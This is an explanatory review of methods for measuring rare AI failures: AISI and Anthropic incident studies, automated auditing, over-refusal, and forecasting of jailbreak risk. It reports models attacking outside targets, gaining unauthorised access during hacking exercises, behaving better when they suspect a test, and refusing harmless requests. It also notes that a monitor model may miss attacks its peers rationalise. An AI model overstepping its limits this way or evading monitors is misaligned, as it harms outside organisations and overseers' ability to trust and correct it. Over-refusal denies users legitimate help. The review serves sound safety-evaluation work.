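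The replay measures the chance that a model continues an attack from the worst moment of the worst run, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos 5 attacks 100% of the time. If one run in 43 reached such a moment and the model always continued the attack from there, it would continue an attack in about 2% of runs.

To find out whether the behaviour extended beyond this case, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 new simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not doing so in the other runs.

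| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
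| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The incident was evidently not a one-off, since six of the eight models did something similar at least once. The last column matters most for the bottom two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might score well above zero.

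These rates come from difficult hacking exercises with safeguards off, and the researchers do not claim that they apply to other work. The scenarios also grew out of an incident that AISI studied because Mythos 5 had behaved badly in it. Choosing a situation for that reason can exaggerate the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models. Writing 100 varied scenarios reduces this problem but may not remove it.

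A model's suspicions can distort the measured rates in either direction. If it concludes that the internet services are fake, it may attack more readily than it would attack real ones. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. If a model suspects that its alignment is being tested, it may behave better than usual. Suppose a model suspects this in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 5% of the others. The measured rate would be 1%, a fifth of its rate when it doesn't suspect a test.

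The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer Claude models. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to almost zero reflects better alignment. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed.

### Four incidents, several denominators

Anthropic had already searched its own records for similar behaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

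Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. This search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

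Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although Claude had not become any safer between the two searches. Most of the added transcripts probably gave it no opportunity to break into anything, so they increased the denominator without testing the behaviour. A more useful denominator would be the number of transcripts in which Claude had both internet access and a hacking task. The resulting rate would still apply only to evaluations, not to customers' use of the model.

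The number of incidents is uncertain too. A search that catches only half of them halves the measured rate, and the first search shows that Anthropic's methods could miss some. The wider search also used Claude to judge transcripts of Claude, so it might have missed behaviour that the model tends to excuse. AISI raises this concern about Mythos 5, whose reasoning during attacks often included unsound arguments that its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepted those arguments would not flag the attacks.

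The ratio between Anthropic's one in 120 million and AISI's 10 in 122 has no useful meaning, because the two figures measure different things. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet during an exercise that invited intrusion, whereas Anthropic counted only successful unauthorised access, across a large set of mostly unrelated transcripts.

Stress tests and monitoring can give very different impressions of the same model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports destructive actions in 18% to 25% of tests where researchers had written the opening steps of the task. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. The two figures measure different behaviours, so they are only loosely comparable.

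### What automated auditors report

AISI ran its 100 scenarios in Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. In tools of this kind, a researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model being tested, called the target. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. It can adapt to what the target does, or go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, often from 1 to 10.

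The result depends on every part of this process. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk includes an appendix with the seeds and the instructions for the auditor and judge, because readers can't interpret the scores without them. An auditor that can go back and retry has more chances to find a failure, so two models are comparable only if the auditor had as many attempts at each. If researchers refined the seeds against one model until it failed, that model will also look worse than others tested on the same seeds.

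The model that looks worst can change depending on how the scores are summarized, even when the transcripts are the same. In the invented example below, each model has 100 conversations. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7, the cutoff used by Bloom, another of Anthropic's auditing tools.

| Model | Scores | Maximum | Mean | Elicitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
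| A | 99 conversations at 1, one at 10 | 10 | 1.09 | 1% |
| B | 80 at 1, 20 at 7 | 7 | 2.20 | 20% |
| C | All 100 at 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0% |

Model A is worst by its maximum, B by its elicitation rate and C by its mean. A also has the best mean, and C has the best maximum and elicitation rate. For a developer worried about catastrophe, A's single score of 10 may matter more than everything else in the table. But it comes from one conversation out of 100, and another 100 might contain three 10s or none. The mean is more stable, but four conversations that each rise from 1 to 2 change it as much as one that rises from 1 to 5. The elicitation rate doesn't reflect how far scores are above or below the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 4 would raise C's rate from 0% to 100%.

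The notes on Mythos Preview describe a chart for which the choice between comparing means and comparing maximums would matter. Mythos Preview's scores for reckless tool use and deception cluster at 1 to 2, while those for Claude Opus 4.6 are scattered up to 8 or 9. If most of Opus 4.6's scores were also low, comparing means would hide the high scores, and comparing maximums would hide how few conversations received them. Publishing the full distribution avoids both problems.

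All three summaries also take an average or maximum over the seeds, which researchers choose because they expect trouble. Changing the mix of seeds can change which of two models scores worse, even if neither model changes, since one may do worse under threats and the other when offered tempting shortcuts.

### When the search finds nothing

A clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a small test will usually miss a rare failure. How much the result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the test was to catch a dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and safe models always pass. If the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If the test catches only one in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 18%.

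*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports tests of whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, even when they varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, the model's independence and whether it faced replacement. The result is more convincing because the models could not reliably tell the test transcripts from real use. But Souly cautions that the range of scenarios was limited and that the models may have recognised the tests, so the result is stronger evidence about situations like those tested than about sabotage in general.

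A developer's case for safety usually combines many such results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

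METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. In the example above, this doubt would mean that the test may catch far fewer than nine in ten dangerous models.

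How long the conclusion holds depends on the reason for agreeing with it. If a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, a clean result is poor evidence about a more capable successor. GPT-5.5's zero in AISI's scenarios has the same weakness. Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

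### The cost of training on worst cases

Developers often respond to a red team's findings by training the model to refuse the prompts that worked. This lowers the attack success rate but can make the model less useful to ordinary users. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues added varying numbers of harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, to the training data of small open models. A few hundred, or about 3% of the data, made the models much safer. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Because the study varied the amount of safety training directly, it is good evidence that the training caused the refusals, at least in models of that size and period.

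In the AISI study of research sabotage, Souly found that two newer models also often refused legitimate research tasks. A test for sabotage alone would have counted those refusals as good behaviour. The study did not establish that training against harmful prompts caused them.

A safety filter can block most attacks with few extra refusals if developers measure those refusals and adjust for them. In 2025, Anthropic tested filters trained to block attempts to extract dangerous information from Claude. An early version blocked too many harmless requests. A later one cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. At a million requests a day, that would still be 3,800 more refusals, which the attack success rate does not measure.

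Tests of excessive refusal usually select extreme cases too, because they consist of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. If a model refuses 30% of such prompts, and they make up 0.1% of its traffic, those refusals affect only 0.03% of all requests. The model could also refuse kinds of ordinary requests that the test's writers never thought of. Measuring the overall refusal rate requires a sample of ordinary requests.

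## Can rare failures be forecast from ordinary samples?

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 randomly chosen prompts through a model and gets no harmful answers. The average failure rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in N tests is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate:

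p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Recording only whether each answer was harmful also loses information. One prompt might produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and another once in a billion, but a single answer to either would probably be harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities and used the highest ones to forecast failures among far more prompts than they had tested.

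### Worst prompt, frequency and aggregate risk

The elicitation probability p(x) of a prompt x is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n new prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. If the prompts are attacks, it measures how well the best one works. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5, so it counts prompts that produce the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

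1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is over 99.99%.

To forecast these quantities, the researchers need to know how high elicitation probabilities go among prompts rarer than any in the test. Let Q_p(n) be the elicitation probability that one in n prompts reaches or exceeds. They use Q_p(n) as the forecast of worst-query risk, although the highest of n random draws varies around it. They forecast the behaviour frequency as 1/n′, where n′ satisfies Q_p(n′) = τ. To forecast the aggregate risk, they simulate n prompts, using measured probabilities for the common ones and forecast probabilities for the rarest, and apply the formula above.

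### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1, so every forecast of ψ converts back to a valid probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The forecast assumes that among the highest scores, log S falls in a straight line,

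log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative.

The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ and β set its location and spread. When x is large, this is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x.

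The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the method still has to be tested against data.

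They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Since a share 1/n of prompts scores above Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds,

log(1/n) = a Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign in front of b, which appears to be a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign. The last step is to turn the score back into a probability, e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

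For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has 0.01. (Two points are enough to draw a line, though the real method uses ten.)

| Rarity of prompt | ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.05 (forecast) |
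| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 0.26 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in rarity adds about 0.41 to ψ. The worst prompts in the test work about one time in a hundred, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts would work about one time in eight. About one prompt in 47 million would work half the time.

Small errors in the measured values grow the further the line is extended. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would drop from 0.13 to 0.04, and a probability of 0.02 would raise it to 0.29.

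### Checking the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The target behaviour was usually one specific sentence containing harmful information, because the researchers could calculate its exact probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling. For each of four Claude models, they then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

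They compared the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
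| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts differed from the actual probabilities by less than 0.02 on average.

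The direction of the errors also matters, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the log-normal method's. With 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores are the top 1% instead of the top 10%, so they are better evidence about the extreme.

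The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. When no test prompt produced the key term half of the time but a later one did, the forecast exceeded 50% in three-quarters of these cases.

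The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for ordinary roles such as a medical or sales assistant. For each prompt, they measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that resists a temporary shutdown. The average error was 0.06 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal method. The researchers caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

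Red teams could use the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from a better, more expensive one. They picked the option with the higher worst-query risk 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a related method for predicting an attack's success rate over many tries from a small number of them.

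None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would require extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the researchers had no data to check a forecast over that range.

### Measuring small probabilities

Unless the target is an exact sentence, the forecast requires many sampled answers to each test prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each, 74% got at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

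As in red teaming, a judge's false alarms add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, with independent errors, it would flag 63% of requests after 10,000 tries each, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's figure was lower, which suggests that the judge was more accurate than that on Olmo's answers.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by creating an unsafe version of the model. They find the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and partly remove it. Then they sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe one (a form of importance sampling). An answer that the original is 1,000 times less likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure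 rate, but a few very large weights can make it noisy, so they tune the unsafe version to stay close to the original.

The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could measure a harmful-answer probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

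These estimates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 estimates tends to overstate the risk (the winner's curse), but fresh samples confirmed that the effect was real. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

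Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions were close, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Angell's team took F directly from the test prompts instead of extending a line, so the formula assigns zero probability to a prompt worse than the worst one tested. The new prompts were also very similar to the old ones. If the researchers split the rewordings at random, nearly every request had some of its rewordings in both groups. The result supports the probability estimates, but it isn't evidence that anyone can forecast risks beyond those in the test.

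Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use an unsafe version of the model, but extrapolate from it. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer tends to refuse, and measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend gets closer to the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. They tested whether this could separate requests with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from those with none. It did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

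Their method also beat importance sampling, but for that comparison they sampled from the fully unsafe version, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The test covered only one model and measured whether the method ranked requests correctly, not whether its estimated rates were accurate.

### Estimates that collapse to zero

Both methods build on a narrower problem from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton studied very small models that always choose the most probable token, so chance entered only through the input. They tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token on inputs from a precisely defined distribution, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A random sample of practical size would almost always give an estimate of zero.

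Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating how often a model produces the token. The first searches for inputs that produce it, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. The second extrapolates from the model's internal activity. One version of the second method splits the activity for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Ten thousand inputs then give 100 million combinations, but the calculation is correct only if the two parts are independent.

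Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero, while recombination tends to overestimate. Their own method works in stages, each of which keeps only the activity closest to producing the token. For example, if one case in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

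When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the staged method did best on models with one and four layers and nearly tied on a model with two. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. An audit for catastrophic risks might accept many overestimates to avoid a single underestimate.

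### Why the line can miss

Even perfectly measured probabilities do not guarantee a good forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the errors of the Gumbel-tail method and found several causes. The first is noise, which affects every model, even if the tail really is a straight line. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity is random and typically about 1.8 times greater. The fitted scores therefore usually rise too fast with rarity, and the forecast tends to be too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the worst-query risk about twice as often as they underestimated it. Assigning the rarities differently can remove the average bias, but not the noise.

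The tail may also be curved. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line beyond the tested range, and too low if they rise faster.

The forecast is most dangerously wrong when the test contains no examples of a rare kind of prompt. Suppose that in the example with the table, one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual format that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no prompts in that format. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would then still be 0.13, but about ten of those prompts would use the format, and about nine would get harmful answers. The ten highest test scores would all come from ordinary prompts, so they could lie exactly on a straight line even though the forecast was wrong.

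Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real data as well. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change of source can't explain the error.

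### Training a model to be predictable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more likely to produce harmful outputs. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a harmful output rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers therefore block the part of each training update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

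The first experiment used a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training the model simply to leak less. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the method reduced the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training to score well.

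Some of the improvement in the password game came from making the model much safer and compressing its risk scores. A version of the method that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The new prompts were all of kinds that had appeared in training, so the method offers no assurance about kinds of attack that nobody has thought to include.

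### When the prompts change

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. An attacker who improves a prompt after each failed attempt may soon find one that random sampling would produce once in a trillion draws. A forecast for the worst of 100,000 random prompts is therefore of little use for predicting that attacker's success.

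A change in the distribution of prompts can make the forecast less accurate even without an attacker. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases over enough uses. For example, replacing one prompt in ten million hardly changes any average, but the replacements can determine the worst result in a billion uses. A long extrapolation therefore isn't justified just because the test prompts resemble real ones on the whole.

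Developers can reduce the problem by testing on recent conversations from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. Researchers took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, they compared these rates with the rates in real use. Because they counted failures directly instead of extrapolating, the comparison shows how much error comes from changed conditions alone.

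Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking that the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, so the simulated environment caused the difference, for example because software tools behaved differently in it. Using the older model's conversations added much less error. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

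Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But developers most need to know about large changes, and the forecasts did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

This study found that changes in prompts between neighbouring releases had a modest effect, but it covered only ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The data excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, and a new use or a new attack could shift the prompts much further. The researchers also set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. In a service with a million conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 30 times a day.

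## Which sampling designs measure both the typical case and the extreme?

Forecasting methods estimate extreme cases from ordinary ones. Testers can also sample extreme cases on purpose and still learn about the typical case, as long as they record how they selected each case.

### Weighting each part of the range

In stratified sampling, a researcher divides the population into groups called strata, samples each one separately, and weights the results by the strata's sizes. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the population, and a label is right on a share r_h of the cases sampled from it, the estimate for the whole population is

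W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + …

Suppose a researcher ranks all the passages that activate a feature by strength of activation. The feature's label is right on 95% of the top 1%, 70% of the next 9% and 40% of the rest. The weighted figure is

0.01 × 95% + 0.09 × 70% + 0.90 × 40% = 43%.

Reading only the strongest passages would give 95%, and averaging the three figures without weights would give 68%. The stratified sample provides both the 43% for a typical activating passage and the 95% for the strongest ones.

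Ranking the passages is cheap because a computer does it. Judging whether the label fits costs more, so the researcher has to decide how many passages to judge in each stratum. The table compares three ways to divide 300 passages. (The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.)

| Passages judged in the top 1%, next 9% and rest | Standard error for all passages | Standard error for the top 1% |
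|---|---|---|
| 3, 27 and 270 | 2.8 points | 12.6 points |
| 60, 60 and 180 | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 100, 100 and 100 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |

Dividing the passages among the strata in proportion to their size provides almost no information about the top 1%. Moving 90 passages out of the largest stratum fixes this problem and makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise.

Activation deciles are all the same size, so they need no weights. EleutherAI also tests non-activating passages, which form another stratum that is far larger in ordinary text and would need its own weight.

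If the weights are wrong, the weighted figure is wrong too. For example, if the three strata made up 5%, 25% and 70% of the activating passages in users' conversations, the same label would be right for 50% of those passages, not 43%. Stratified sampling can also miss rare cases inside a large stratum. If one in 1,000 passages in the bottom 90% is dangerous in some way, a sample of 180 from that stratum has only about a one in six chance of including any.

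### Weighting each case

Importance sampling gives every case its own weight. Let p(x) be the chance that a random draw from ordinary use is case x, and q(x) the chance that the researcher's procedure picks it. The researcher draws n cases using q and measures some quantity f(x) on each, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the average of f in ordinary use is

(1/n) × the sum of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the n cases.

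The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero for every failure that could occur in ordinary use.

Angell and colleagues, who used this method to estimate how often models answer harmfully, note that the best q is proportional to p(x) × f(x). When f marks failures, this q draws only failures, each in proportion to how common it is. Nobody can do this exactly, because it requires knowing the failures in advance, so researchers look for an approximation that takes little compute. The gain is largest for rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues also tested leading questions that invited models to flatter the user or make things up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

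A poor choice of q can ruin the estimate. Suppose 1% of prompts look suspicious and 10% of those lead to a failure, while only 0.01% of the other prompts do. The true failure rate is about 0.11%. If a tester draws 990 suspicious prompts and 10 others, each suspicious prompt gets a weight of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.01, or 99.

In about 999 of every 1,000 repeats of this test, none of the ten ordinary-looking prompts would fail, and the estimate would be about 0.10%. In the remaining one, a single failure would raise the estimate to about 10%. The average estimate over all the repeats is correct, but the tester runs the test only once. If the tester had drawn no ordinary-looking prompts, the estimate would stay at 0.10% however often those prompts failed.

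Including some ordinary cases limits how much any one case can change the estimate. If a fifth of the sample comes from ordinary use, q(x) is at least a fifth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 5. In a sample of 1,000, one failure adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the estimate.

### Scoring neuron labels on all images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling in *Beyond Top Activations* to test labels for neurons in vision models. Most earlier studies had asked people whether a label fit the images that activated a neuron most. Oikarinen's team instead estimated the correlation, over a whole dataset, between a neuron's activation and whether the image shows the labeled concept. Strong activations still influence the correlation more than weak ones, but an image that shows the concept without activating the neuron now counts against the label.

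Paying people to check 50,000 images for one label costs about $600, so a study of a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million. A small random sample is a poor substitute because few images show any given concept. The raters also made mistakes in about 23% of their judgements. If three raters vote on each image, the majority will still be wrong about 13% of the time. So if only one image in 1,000 shows a concept, they would report it in about 130 of the others.

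To choose informative images, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They drew most images with a probability proportional to

|activation − average activation| × |SigLIP score − average SigLIP score|

and the other fifth at random, then weighted each image by p(x)/q(x). They also replaced majority votes with the probability that the concept is present, given the votes and the raters' error rate. For a concept with a prior probability of 5%, three yes votes out of three raise the probability only to 66%, and two out of three raise it to 15%.

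Oikarinen and colleagues report that guided sampling cut the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the new way of counting votes cut the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together they made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper, so testing 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

The saving depends on how accurate the guide is. In a simulation without rater errors, Oikarinen and colleagues grouped 2,048 neurons by how often the guide, SigLIP, scored an image with the concept higher than one without it. The table gives the average relative error in the correlation estimated using 180 images per neuron.

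| How often SigLIP ranked the two images correctly | Neurons | Error with random sampling | Error with guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 60–80% | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 80–95% | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 95–99% | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Over 99% | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

A guide model that was barely better than guessing gave almost no benefit but did no harm. The researchers think this is because the procedure still favoured images that activated the neuron strongly. Sampling by activation alone also clearly beat random sampling.

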